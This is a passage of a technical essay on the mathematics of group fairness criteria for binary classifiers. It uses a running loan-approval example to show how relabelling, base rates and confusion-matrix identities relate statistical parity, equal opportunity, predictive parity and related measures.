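The gap in true positive rates is now −0.20, which is the old gap in false positive rates with its sign reversed. The gap in false positive rates is now −0.30, the old gap in true positive rates with its sign reversed. Equal opportunity and predictive equality have therefore swapped. Predictive parity and negative predictive parity have also swapped, but their gaps keep their signs. Accuracy is unchanged. The selection rate becomes its complement, because the model predicts default for everyone it does not predict will repay. The gap in selection rates changes sign but is zero in the same cases, so statistical parity is the same criterion under either labeling.

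Defrance and De Bie use these relations to prove that if a set of criteria can hold together, so can the set those criteria become when the positive and negative labels are swapped (Proposition 3.4). They picture the swap as rotating each confusion matrix by 180 degrees. In the proof, they check the criteria one at a time, as above, and note that treatment equality is unaffected, since two groups with equal ratios of false negatives to false positives also have equal ratios of false positives to false negatives. The proposition explains why equal opportunity appears as often as predictive equality in their list of possible combinations, and predictive parity as often as negative predictive parity.

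Swapping the labels also reveals an error in the paper's text, which lists equal opportunity, predictive parity and accuracy equality among the sets of three that the swap leaves unchanged. The swap turns that set into predictive equality, negative predictive parity and accuracy equality, and the paper's table lists both sets as impossible. The correct set is equal opportunity, predictive equality and accuracy equality.

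Two criteria that turn into each other when the labels are swapped can still have unrelated values. *The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) reports no rank correlation between the true positive rate and the true negative rate, or between the positive and negative predictive values, across 10,000 randomly drawn confusion matrices. The two rates in each pair are computed from different cells of the matrix. However well a model recognises people who would repay, it can therefore misclassify any share of the defaulters in each group.

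### The effect of choosing the positive class

If a lender treats repayment as the positive class, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a favourable prediction in both groups. If the lender treats default as the positive class, the same requirement is called predictive equality, because an unfavourable prediction about someone who would repay is now a false positive. Equal opportunity then requires the model to correctly identify the same share of defaulters in each group.

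Both lenders could apply the same formula to the same loans and report equal-opportunity gaps of 0.30 and −0.20. A regulator who limited the gap to 0.25 in either direction, without specifying which class is positive, would fail the model under one coding and pass it under the other. Stating the requirement in words avoids this problem, because "of the people who would repay, the model approves the same share in each group" means the same thing whichever class is labeled 1.

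Ratios are less stable than gaps when the labels are swapped, because the ratio of two rates generally differs from the ratio of their complements. The ratio of selection rates is 0.50 when repayment is the positive class and 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 when default is. The two predictive values are an exception because they exchange places without turning into complements. The blue-to-orange ratio for predictions of repayment is 0.86 under both codings, though it is a ratio of positive predictive values when repayment is positive and of negative predictive values when default is.

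The choice of which class to call positive matters most when one outcome is rare. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (Sitarz, 2022) gives the example of a population of 10,000 with 50 positives and a classifier that is right about 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. It produces 45 true positives and 995 false positives, so its positive predictive value is only 0.043, while its negative predictive value is 0.9994. Swapping the labels exchanges these two values. It also raises the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value, from 0.08 to 0.95, even though the classifier's behaviour hasn't changed.

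A second group of 10,000 has 100 positives and the same 90% accuracy on each class. Its positive predictive value is 0.083, about twice the first group's, while its negative predictive value is 0.9989, almost identical to the first group's. An auditor who codes the rare outcome as positive and compares ratios will find a serious failure of predictive parity, while one who codes the common outcome as positive will find that parity holds to within 0.001. For a rare outcome, it is therefore better to report both predictive values, and anyone who reports only one should say which outcome it concerns.

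Defrance and De Bie suggest that when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the best set of criteria may be one that changes when the labels are swapped. For example, wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one do different harm to different people, and a criterion that does not distinguish between the two mistakes cannot reflect that.

With three or more outcomes, such as several credit tiers, no single class is the positive one. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, list equal opportunity and predictive equality as impossible to generalise to this setting, but they extend statistical parity, equalized odds and accuracy equality. The binary versions of these three are also the ones that stay the same when the labels are swapped. An analyst can still reduce the data to two classes by setting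 one tier against all the others, but Grazioso and colleagues warn that this merges the remaining tiers and can hide disparities among them.

### Exchanging truth and prediction

A confusion matrix compares two lists of labels, and the arithmetic does not depend on which list is correct. Suppose two radiologists read the same scans and nobody yet knows which patients are ill. A hospital can treat either doctor's readings as the reference and the other's as the prediction. Swapping the two turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, while the scans on which the doctors agree stay in the same cells.

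In the loan example, swapping the labels gives the orange group TP 28, FN 8, FP 12 and TN 12, and the blue group TP 8, FN 4, FP 12 and TN 16.

| Rate after the exchange | Orange | Blue | Gap | The same rate before the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40/60 = 0.67 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 0.17 | Base rate |
| True positive rate | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.11 | Positive predictive value |
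| False positive rate | 12/24 = 0.50 | 12/28 = 0.43 | 0.07 | 1 − negative predictive value |
| Positive predictive value | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.30 | True positive rate |
| Negative predictive value | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 | −0.20 | True negative rate |
| Accuracy | 40/60 = 0.67 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.07 | Accuracy |

Swapping the true and predicted labels exchanges false positives and false negatives. This turns equal opportunity into predictive parity, because the true positive rate divides true positives by the sum of true positives and false negatives, while the positive predictive value uses false positives in place of false negatives. The same swap turns predictive equality into negative predictive parity. Accuracy doesn't change, because it counts only true positives and true negatives, which the swap leaves in place.

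Statistical parity turns into equality of base rates, which is not a criterion for classifiers because changing the model cannot change who would repay. Defrance and De Bie's proposition therefore has no full counterpart for this exchange. They count a set of criteria as possible only if it can hold over a range of unequal base rates, and any set containing statistical parity would turn into one that requires equal base rates.

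Garg and colleagues write the relation between truth and prediction as a single equation, which splits the joint probability of outcome and prediction within a group G in two ways:

P(Y, Ŷ | G) = P(Y | Ŷ, G) × P(Ŷ | G) = P(Ŷ | Y, G) × P(Y | G)

The middle expression multiplies the quantities behind the two predictive parities by the quantity behind statistical parity. The expression on the right multiplies the quantities behind equalized odds by the base rate. For the orange group's true positives, the two products are 0.78 × 0.60 and 0.70 × 0.67, and both equal 28/60.

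Any identity that holds for every confusion matrix must also hold after the exchange, so each formula written in base rates and error rates has a twin written in selection rates and predictive values. The formula for accuracy, p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR, gives

Accuracy = SR × PPV + (1 − SR) × NPV

and the formula for the selection rate gives a formula for the base rate:

p = SR × PPV + (1 − SR) × (1 − NPV)

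For the orange group, these come to 0.467 + 0.200 = 0.67 in both cases. The formula for PPV as odds has a twin as well:

TPR/(1 − TPR) = [SR/(1 − SR)] × [PPV/(1 − NPV)]

Two groups with the same predictive values but different selection rates have different true positive rates, just as two groups with the same error rates but different base rates have different positive predictive values. These results are algebraically symmetrical, but a lender can control the selection rate and not the base rate. It can approve more people by moving a cut-off, although this usually changes the predictive values too.

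*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure as symmetric if exchanging the true and predicted labels leaves its value unchanged, and as class-symmetric if renaming the classes does. Of the rates behind the six criteria, accuracy has both properties and the others have neither. The F1 score is symmetric but not class-symmetric. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, is class-symmetric but not symmetric. Gösgens and colleagues think symmetry is often desirable in a measure of similarity, but accept that some applications have reasons to treat true and predicted labels differently. Fairness is plausibly one of these applications, since a person denied a loan can object to the prediction but not to the true label.

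### Exchanging false positives with true negatives

Neither of these exchanges connects statistical parity with accuracy equality. Brzezinski and colleagues point out that the formulas behind these two criteria differ in one term. The selection rate is (TP + FP)/n and accuracy is (TP + TN)/n, so replacing each group's true negatives with its false positives turns accuracy equality into statistical parity.

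The full exchange gives the orange group TP 28, FN 12, FP 12 and TN 8, and the blue group TP 8, FN 12, FP 16 and TN 4. This is the same as reversing the prediction for every applicant who would default and leaving the others alone. No lender could do this without already knowing who would default, so the exchange is useful only for the algebra. It also turns the question "did the model predict repayment?" into "was the model right?"

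| Rate after the exchange | Orange | Blue | Gap | The same rate before the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40/60 = 0.67 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.07 | Accuracy |
| Accuracy | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 | 0.30 | Selection rate |
| True positive rate | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.30 | True positive rate |
| False positive rate | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 | −0.20 | True negative rate |
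| Positive predictive value | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/24 = 0.33 | 0.37 | TP/(TP + TN) |
| Negative predictive value | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0.15 | FP/(FP + FN) |

Swapping false positives with true negatives does not change whether equal opportunity or predictive equality holds, because the swap happens entirely among actual negatives. It also leaves the number of actual positives and negatives in each group unchanged, which is why Brzezinski and colleagues find identical distributions of gaps for statistical parity and accuracy equality when they count every possible confusion matrix.

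The two predictive parities turn into conditions outside the six. Predictive parity becomes the requirement that groups have the same share of true positives among their correct predictions. Negative predictive parity becomes the requirement that groups have the same share of false positives among their errors, which is equivalent to treatment equality.

### Nine quantities from three splits

These relations follow from the three ways to divide the four cells into two pairs. Dividing them by true label pairs TP with FN and FP with TN. Dividing them by prediction pairs TP with FP and FN with TN. Dividing them by whether the prediction was right pairs TP with TN and FP with FN. Each division gives one pair's share of the whole group and one cell's share of each pair, so the three divisions give nine quantities.

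| Split | Quantity | Orange | Blue | Criterion when equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By truth | (TP + FN)/n, base rate | 0.67 | 0.50 | None (a fact about the data) |
| By truth | TP/(TP + FN), true positive rate | 0.70 | 0.40 | Equal opportunity |
| By truth | FP/(FP + TN), false positive rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | Predictive equality |
| By prediction | (TP + FP)/n, selection rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | Statistical parity |
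| By prediction | TP/(TP + FP), positive predictive value | 0.78 | 0.67 | Predictive parity |
| By prediction | TN/(TN + FN), negative predictive value | 0.50 | 0.57 | Negative predictive parity |
| By right or wrong | (TP + TN)/n, accuracy | 0.67 | 0.60 | Accuracy equality |
| By right or wrong | TP/(TP + TN) | 0.70 | 0.33 | None of those defined here |
| By right or wrong | FN/(FN + FP) | 0.60 | 0.75 | Treatment equality |

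Complements add nothing to the list, because a quantity and its complement have gaps of the same size between groups. Piérard and colleagues count 50 probabilities that can be calculated from a confusion matrix by dividing the sum of some cells by the sum of a larger set that includes them. The nine quantities and their complements account for 18 of the 50. Of the others, 24 have three cells in the denominator, such as TP/(TP + FP + FN), and 8 divide either one cell or the sum of the other three by the total of all four.

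The six criteria use six of the nine quantities. Treatment equality uses a seventh, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ ≠ Y), the probability that an error concerns someone who is actually positive. This is the share of false negatives among a group's errors. Treatment equality compares the ratio FN/FP, which is not a probability, but two groups have the same ratio exactly when they have the same share. The criterion can therefore be expressed as a probability, although Defrance and De Bie state that it cannot. In the loan example, the ratios of 1.5 and 3 become shares of 0.60 and 0.75. The share is also defined when a group has false negatives but no false positives, where the ratio would require division by zero.

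A similar pattern appears in Defrance and De Bie's paper, which assigns each criterion an "orientation" on the confusion matrix. With the truth in rows and the prediction in columns, equal opportunity and predictive equality are horizontal, the two predictive parities are vertical, and treatment equality is diagonal. Statistical parity and accuracy equality use the whole board, as the paper puts it. Pairs of criteria with the same orientations produce equations of the same form, which Defrance and De Bie used to check their calculations.

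The three splits also show which criteria an exchange can connect. Renaming the classes reorders the cells within each split but leaves the splits themselves unchanged, so it never turns equal opportunity into predictive parity. Exchanging truth and prediction swaps the split by truth with the split by prediction. Exchanging false positives with true negatives swaps the split by prediction with the split by right or wrong. Applied in sequence, the three exchanges can produce all 24 orderings of the four cells.

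None of those orderings turns an overall share into a share within a pair of cells, so statistical parity and accuracy equality form one family and the other four criteria form another. The first family uses rates whose denominator is the size of the whole group, which the classifier cannot change and which is never zero. Rates in the second family are divided by the size of only part of the group, so they are undefined when that part is empty. For example, if a lender rejects everyone in a group, the positive predictive value is 0/0.

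### The Tile

Piérard and colleagues have drawn some of these symmetries as a map. The Tile is a square on which every point is a different score for a classifier. They designed it to show how a ranking of classifiers depends on the importance a user attaches to each kind of success and error. The horizontal coordinate a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on true positives relative to true negatives. The vertical coordinate b is the weight on false negatives relative to false positives. The score at a point is

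R(a, b) = [a × TP + (1 − a) × TN] / [a × TP + (1 − a) × TN + b × FN + (1 − b) × FP]

Setting both weights to 1 removes TN and FP and leaves the true positive rate, in the upper right corner. Setting both to 0 leaves the true negative rate, in the lower left. The positive predictive value is in the lower right corner and the negative predictive value in the upper left. At the centre, where all four weights are 1/2, the score is accuracy.

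Renaming the classes replaces a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b, which rotates the square half a turn and moves each corner to the opposite one. Exchanging truth and prediction replaces only b with 1 − b, which reflects the square top to bottom, so the true positive rate becomes the positive predictive value. Both operations leave accuracy at the centre. Piérard and colleagues also consider reversing every prediction while keeping the truth unchanged. This reflects the square across the diagonal between the true positive and true negative rates and replaces every score with its complement. Equal opportunity and predictive equality still compare the same quantities, while the two predictive parities become each other.

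Statistical parity compares selection rates, which cannot be placed on the Tile. Every score on the Tile has only correct predictions in its numerator, whereas the selection rate also counts false positives. A classifier can raise its selection rate by making more mistakes, so the selection rate does not measure how well it performs.

Though the map is meant for ranking classifiers, it can also compare one classifier's performance on two groups. This grid gives the gap between the orange and blue groups at nine points:

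| | a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | −0.07 (negative predictive value) | 0.13 | 0.30 (true positive rate) |
| b = 1/2 | −0.12 | 0.07 (accuracy) | 0.24 (F1 score) |
| b = 0 | −0.20 (true negative rate) | −0.04 | 0.11 (positive predictive value) |

The model does better for the orange group on the right side of the map, where true positives count, and better for the blue group on the left, where true negatives count. Since the score changes smoothly, the gap between the groups' scores must be zero somewhere in between. Along the middle row this happens at a = 0.31, where each true negative has 2.25 times the weight of a true positive and both groups score 0.63. An analyst who designs a score after seeing the results could therefore present this model as treating the groups equally, which is a good reason to choose the criterion before looking at the data.

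Averaging the four corners gives a comparison that depends neither on how the classes are coded nor on the direction of prediction. Gösgens and colleagues propose this average, which they call symmetric balanced accuracy. It has all the properties they consider desirable except that it cannot serve as a mathematical distance. Sitarz takes the harmonic mean of the same four rates instead, so that one very low rate pulls the whole score down. Piérard and colleagues object that neither average satisfies their axioms for ranking classifiers, and recommend averaging the weights rather than the scores. For the four corners, this gives a = b = 1/2, which is accuracy. For the loan model, symmetric balanced accuracy is 0.64 for the orange group and 0.61 for the blue group, a gap about half as large as the gap in accuracy. Both gaps are small because the model's advantages for each group partly cancel,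 as they would in any symmetric average.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers usually sort group criteria into three classes. Independence requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the group A. Separation requires the prediction to be independent of the group among people with the same actual outcome Y. Sufficiency requires the actual outcome to be independent of the group among people with the same prediction.

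For a binary classifier, independence is statistical parity. Separation is equalized odds, which combines equal opportunity and predictive equality. Sufficiency combines predictive parity and negative predictive parity. Separation compares across groups how often the classifier is right within each true class, and sufficiency compares how often it is right within each predicted class. Swapping truth and prediction therefore turns separation into sufficiency, while swapping the positive and negative classes exchanges the two halves of each criterion.

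The classes also suit different beliefs about the groups. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) associates separation and sufficiency with the view that groups really differ in behaviour, so that a fair model needs equal error rates. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in one sex. Doctors then have no reason to want equal rates of predicted illness, and separation or sufficiency will usually matter more to them than independence.

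Accuracy equality fits none of the three definitions, and authors classify it differently. Brzezinski and colleagues group it with statistical parity under independence. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* lists it among metrics based on the confusion matrix, which the survey relates to separation. Grazioso and colleagues give accuracy its own row, separate from the three classes.

Classifying accuracy equality as a form of independence conflicts with the definition of independence. *Fair Models in Credit* notes that independence is distinctive because it does not use the actual outcome, but accuracy can't be calculated without that outcome. Neither condition implies the other. A perfect loan model would have an accuracy of 1 in both groups and selection rates of 0.67 and 0.50, so accuracy equality would hold and independence would fail. The classifier that Rivas and Frank constructed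 satisfies independence, but it is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, so its accuracies are 1 and 0.

Separation also does not guarantee accuracy equality, because two groups with the same error rates can have different base rates and therefore different accuracies. Sufficiency does not guarantee it either. If both groups have a positive predictive value of 0.80 and a negative predictive value of 0.60, but their selection rates are 0.50 and 0.25, their accuracies are 0.70 and 0.65.

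Brzezinski and colleagues' grouping reflects a similarity in form between accuracy equality and statistical parity. Accuracy equality requires the correctness of a prediction to be independent of the group, just as statistical parity requires the prediction itself to be. This similarity explains why the gaps of the two criteria have the same distribution, but it does not mean that a theorem about independence applies to accuracy equality. It is therefore safer to classify accuracy equality separately, as Grazioso and colleagues do in their table.

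## Ratios at which criteria coincide

Two criteria can coincide without any relabelling when the counts are in a particular ratio. At some ratios two rates are equal, and at others one criterion implies another. Most of these cases arise because each cell of the confusion matrix can be calculated in two ways.

### Two products for each cell

A cell's share of its group is the product of two rates, starting either from the actual outcomes or from the predictions:

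| Cell | Starting from actual outcomes | Starting from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| TP/n | p × TPR | SR × PPV |
| TN/n | (1 − p) × TNR | (1 − SR) × NPV |
| FP/n | (1 − p) × FPR | SR × (1 − PPV) |
| FN/n | p × FNR | (1 − SR) × (1 − NPV) |

The top row gives the identity SR × PPV = p × TPR, from which Garg and colleagues derive most of their comparisons. Dividing both sides by SR × TPR gives

PPV/TPR = p/SR

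The right-hand side is the ratio of the number of people who would repay to the number the lender approves. In the orange group, 40 people would repay and the lender approves 36, so the PPV is 40/36 = 1.11 times the TPR. In the blue group, the numbers are 20 and 12, so the PPV is 1.67 times the TPR. A lender that approves fewer people than would repay has a higher PPV than TPR.

Therefore, if equal opportunity holds and the TPR is above zero, predictive parity holds exactly when p/SR is the same in both groups. Suppose the lender approves six more blue applicants who would repay. The blue counts become TP 14, FN 6, FP 4 and TN 16, and the TPR rises to 14/20 = 0.70, the same as in the orange group. The lender now approves 18 blue applicants, so p/SR is 20/18 = 1.11, which also matches the orange group, and both PPVs are 0.78. If the lender also approved two more blue applicants who would default,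 p/SR would fall to 1 and the blue PPV to 0.70, and predictive parity would fail again.

The second row of the table gives the matching identity for negative predictions:

NPV/TNR = (1 − p)/(1 − SR)

If predictive equality holds and the TNR is above zero, negative predictive parity holds exactly when (1 − p)/(1 − SR) is the same in both groups. In the original loan example, this ratio is 20/24 = 0.83 for orange and 20/28 = 0.71 for blue.

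### Ratios between the two groups' cells

In *FACT*, Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) write predictive parity as a comparison between groups, in which the ratio of the two groups' true positives must equal the ratio of their false positives. The other criteria that use only part of a group can also be written as a requirement that two cells have the same orange-to-blue ratio.

| Cells with the same orange-to-blue ratio | Condition |
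|---|---|
| TP and FN | Equal opportunity |
| FP and TN | Predictive equality |
| TP and FP | Predictive parity |
| TN and FN | Negative predictive parity |
| FN and FP | Treatment equality |
| TP and TN | Equal share of true positives among correct predictions |

In the original loan example, the ratios are 28/8 = 3.5 for TP, 12/12 = 1 for FN, 8/4 = 2 for FP and 12/16 = 0.75 for TN. No two are equal, so all six conditions fail. After the lender approves the six extra blue applicants, the ratios for TP, FN and FP are all 2, and only the ratio for TN differs.

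Four cells form six pairs, and the table contains all of them. Whenever two conditions have a cell in common, they imply a third condition, provided that none of the cells is zero. For example, equal opportunity gives TP and FN the same ratio, and predictive parity gives TP and FP the same ratio, so FN and FP must also have the same ratio, which is treatment equality. There are four such sets, and in each of them any two conditions imply the remaining one:

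- equal opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality
- predictive equality, negative predictive parity and treatment equality
- equal opportunity, negative predictive parity and an equal ratio of TP to TN
- predictive equality, predictive parity and an equal ratio of TP to TN

Defrance and De Bie found both sets of criteria that contain treatment equality. When treatment equality holds, meaning the ratio of false negatives to false positives is the same in both groups, a lender who achieves equal opportunity also achieves predictive parity, and a lender who achieves predictive equality also achieves negative predictive parity. The corrected loan example satisfies treatment equality, with a ratio of 1.5 in both groups (12/8 and 6/4), but fails predictive equality (FPRs of 0.40 and 0.20) and negative predictive parity (NPVs of 0.50 and 0.73).

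Statistical parity can also be tested by comparing the groups' counts. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves that statistical parity is equivalent to a test called demographic population representativity, which requires a group's share of the positive predictions to equal its share of the population. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for this test where an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. In the original loan example, orange applicants are 60% of the population but 75% of the people approved (36 of 48). The two tests always agree on whether parity holds, but they give different figures when it does not.

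### Ratios within each group

Some ratios make two rates equal within a group. If the two rates are equal in both groups, the criteria based on them have identical gaps.

**As many false positives as false negatives.** If FP = FN, the lender approves exactly as many people as would repay, though not always the same people. Then SR = p, and the two product identities give PPV = TPR and NPV = TNR. Take these counts for the loan groups:

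| | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR and PPV | TNR and NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 32 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Blue | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Equal opportunity and predictive parity hold, but predictive equality and negative predictive parity fail by the same amount. Statistical parity now requires equal base rates, so it fails by the base-rate gap of 0.17.

**Equal TPR and TNR.** Accuracy is a weighted average of the TPR and the TNR, so when the two rates are equal within a group, accuracy has the same value. If they are equal within every group, equal opportunity, predictive equality and accuracy equality become a single criterion. The two rates are equal when a group's ratio of false negatives to false positives matches its ratio of actual positives to actual negatives. With both rates at 0.80, the orange group has 8 false negatives and 4 false positives, and the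 blue group has 4 of each.

**Equal PPV and NPV.** Accuracy is a weighted average of the PPV and the NPV. If the two are equal within each group, predictive parity, negative predictive parity and accuracy equality are equivalent.

If a classifier predicts half of the actual negatives to be positive (an FPR of 1/2), it produces as many false positives as true negatives. The selection rate then equals accuracy, so statistical parity and accuracy equality coincide.

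These cases can combine. A group with a base rate of 1/2 and as many false positives as false negatives has equal TPR, TNR, PPV, NPV and accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, five criteria may therefore agree because of how the test set was made and where the cut-off lies, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that they measure the same thing.

### Statistical parity and predictive parity together

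When selection rates are equal, the identity SR × PPV = p × TPR turns predictive parity into the requirement that p × TPR be the same in both groups. Garg and colleagues write this as

TPR(orange)/TPR(blue) = p(blue)/p(orange)

If two groups have equal selection rates and equal precision, the ratio of their true positive rates (TPRs) is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. Suppose the lender approves 40% of each group, and three quarters of those approved in each group would repay. Among orange applicants, 18 of the 24 approved would repay, and among blue applicants, 12 of the 16. In total, 40 orange and 20 blue applicants would repay, so the TPRs are 18/40 = 0.45 and 12/20 = 0.60. The ratio of the orange TPR to the blue TPR is 0.75, which is also the ratio of the blue base rate to the orange one.

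Defrance and De Bie find that the groups then have identical shares of true positives and of false positives (here 0.30 and 0.10). The whole difference in base rates must therefore lie among the rejected applicants, so an audit of approved loans alone would not reveal it. In the example, 22 of the 36 rejected orange applicants would have repaid (61%), against 8 of the 24 rejected blue applicants (33%).

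These two criteria together limit the TPR of the group with the higher base rate. Since no TPR can exceed 1, the orange group's TPR cannot exceed 0.75, however good the model is. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.05, the limit would be 0.10, and the lender would have to reject at least nine in ten of the people in the higher-rate group who would repay. Garg and colleagues therefore consider the combination useful only when the ratio of the base rates is close to 1.

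By the same reasoning, if statistical parity holds, negative predictive parity requires the ratio of the groups' TNRs to be the inverse of the ratio of their shares of actual negatives. In the loan example, the orange group's TNR would have to be 1.5 times the blue group's.

### When base rates are equal

Defrance and De Bie note that if two groups have the same base rate, every combination of criteria can hold, because the two confusion matrices can be identical once each is divided by its group's size. Apart from a few degenerate cases, satisfying any two of the six criteria then guarantees that these scaled matrices are identical, so the other four criteria hold as well.

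The proof is easiest to see on a graph where each group is a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. If the shared base rate p is strictly between 0 and 1, these two coordinates determine the share of the group in each cell of its confusion matrix, so two groups at the same point meet all six criteria.

Now fix the blue group's point and ask where the orange group could be if one criterion held. The answer is always a straight line through the blue point:

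| Criterion | Line on which the orange group must lie |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Slopes down, with slope −(1 − p)/p |
| Accuracy equality | Slopes up, with slope (1 − p)/p |
| Equal opportunity | Horizontal |
| Predictive equality | Vertical |
| Predictive parity | Passes through (0, 0) |
| Negative predictive parity | Passes through (1, 1) |

Bargh and colleagues derive the line for statistical parity from the formula for the selection rate, and the line for accuracy follows in the same way. At a fixed base rate, the PPV depends only on TPR/FPR, so groups with the same PPV lie on one line through the origin. The NPV depends only on (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), so groups with the same NPV lie on one line through (1, 1).

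If two criteria hold, the orange group lies on both of their lines. Two different straight lines cross only once, and these cross at the blue point. The orange group must therefore be at the blue point too, and all six criteria hold. The argument fails only when both criteria have the same line. Comparing slopes for each of the 15 pairs gives a complete list of exceptions:

| Pair | Exception | Meaning in the loan example |
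|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity | None | |
| Statistical parity, predictive equality | None | |
| Statistical parity, predictive parity | None | |
| Statistical parity, negative predictive parity | None | |
| Statistical parity, accuracy equality | None | |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality | None | |
| Equal opportunity, accuracy equality | None | |
| Predictive equality, accuracy equality | None | |
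| Equal opportunity, predictive parity | TPR = 0 | Nobody approved would repay |
| Equal opportunity, negative predictive parity | TPR = 1 | Nobody rejected would repay |
| Predictive equality, predictive parity | FPR = 0 | Nobody approved would default |
| Predictive equality, negative predictive parity | FPR = 1 | Nobody rejected would default |
| Predictive parity, accuracy equality | PPV = 1/2 | Half of the approvals are right |
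| Negative predictive parity, accuracy equality | NPV = 1/2 | Half of the rejections are right |
| Predictive parity, negative predictive parity | PPV + NPV = 1 | The prediction carries no information |

The table assumes that the predictive values are defined. If a lender rejects everyone in both groups, the groups share a point and five criteria hold, but predictive parity is undefined because there are no approvals.

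Every exception involves a predictive value. The least obvious is PPV = 1/2. For example, a lender considers two groups of 100 people, each with 30 who would repay. It approves 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second, and half of those approved in each group would repay, so PPV is 1/2 in both. Accuracy is also equal, at 0.70, because half of the 20 additional approvals in the second group are correct and half are mistakes. But the selection rates are 0.20 and 0.40, the TPRs 0.33 and 0.67, the FPRs 0.14 and 0.29, and the NPVs 0.75 and 0.83.

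When PPV + NPV = 1, approved and rejected applicants are equally likely to repay, as they would be if a lender approved applicants at random within each group. If 30% of each group would repay and the lender randomly approves 20% of one group and 60% of the other, the PPV is 0.30 and the NPV is 0.70 in both groups, but the other four criteria fail.

Few systems meet an exception exactly, but many come close. Suppose a disease affects 30% of each group. A screening test finds 99% of the sick people in both groups, but its FPR is 0.10 in one group and 0.50 in the other. Equal opportunity holds exactly, and the NPVs are nearly equal, at 0.995 and 0.992. However, selection rate and accuracy each differ by 0.28, and the PPVs are 0.81 and 0.46. An auditor who checked only equal opportunity and negative predictive parity, with any ordinary tolerance, would miss these differences. If base rates are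 equal and an auditor can check only two criteria, a pair without exceptions is safer, such as equal opportunity with predictive equality.

Nearly equal base rates give a similar result. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR and their base rates differ by 0.01, neither the gap in selection rates nor the gap in accuracy can exceed 0.01. Kim and colleagues saw this in a synthetic dataset where they assigned people to groups at random, which kept the base-rate gap small. Sets of criteria that conflict when base rates differ could be met together there within a much smaller tolerance than in census records or in another synthetic dataset where the group depended on a person's features.

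A model can meet all six criteria and still treat the two groups unequally. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. If the groups' features have different distributions, a model that meets every criterion on the list still fails some other comparison between the groups. Unlike the better-known impossibility results, this one does not require unequal base rates. So when base rates are equal, meeting any pair of criteria that has no exception shows only that the two confusion matrices match in proportion.

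### Rare and common outcomes

When almost nobody in either group is actually positive, the actual negatives dominate every rate that has the whole group as its denominator. The formulas for the selection rate and accuracy make this visible when rearranged:

SR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Accuracy = TNR + p × (TPR − TNR)

The selection rate differs from the FPR by at most p, and accuracy differs from the TNR by at most p. So as p approaches 0 in both groups, the gap in selection rates approaches the FPR gap, and the accuracy gap approaches the TNR gap, which is the FPR gap with its sign reversed. Statistical parity, accuracy equality and predictive equality then become nearly the same criterion.

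When almost everyone is actually positive, the selection rate and accuracy both approach the TPR. Their gaps then approach the TPR gap with the same sign, so in the limit statistical parity and accuracy equality coincide with equal opportunity instead. Matsui Smola and Smola derive a version of the selection-rate split for the whole distribution of a score, which implies the same limits for the selection rate.

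The following table keeps the loan model's original TPRs (0.70 and 0.40) and FPRs (0.40 and 0.20) and changes only the base rates:

| Gap, orange minus blue | Base rates 0.02 and 0.01 | Base rates 0.67 and 0.50 | Base rates 0.98 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| FPR | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Selection rate | 0.204 | 0.300 | 0.296 |
| Accuracy | −0.194 | 0.067 | 0.294 |
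| PPV | 0.015 | 0.111 | −0.007 |
| NPV | −0.003 | −0.071 | 0.026 |

The accuracy gap changes most. The model is much more accurate for blue applicants when repayment is rare and for orange applicants when repayment is common, although its behaviour towards each class of applicant does not change.

The gaps in PPV and NPV between groups nearly vanish when base rates are close to 0 or 1. As the outcome becomes rarer with the FPR fixed above zero, the PPV approaches 0 and the NPV approaches 1 in every group, so both gaps shrink whether or not the model treats the groups alike. The ratio of the PPVs does not shrink in this way. At base rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the PPVs are 0.034 and 0.020, so an orange approval is still 1.7 times as likely to be right.

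For a rare outcome, equal opportunity can therefore fail badly while the gaps on the other criteria stay small. Suppose a disease affects 1% of two groups, and a test has an FPR of 0.05 in both. It detects 90% of the sick people in one group and 30% in the other. The TPR gap is 0.60. The gaps in selection rate, accuracy and NPV are each about 0.006, the FPR gap is zero, and the PPVs are 0.15 and 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.1 for all six criteria, only equal opportunity would fail.

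Equal opportunity is also the hardest of the six to measure in this situation, because the TPR uses only the few actual positives. Brzezinski and colleagues point out that the gap in TPR between groups can take very few distinct values when positives are scarce. If each group has one actual positive, each TPR is either 0 or 1, and the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. If a group has none, the gap is undefined. Auditors of systems that predict rare events therefore need to collect enough actual positives from each group to assess equal opportunity.

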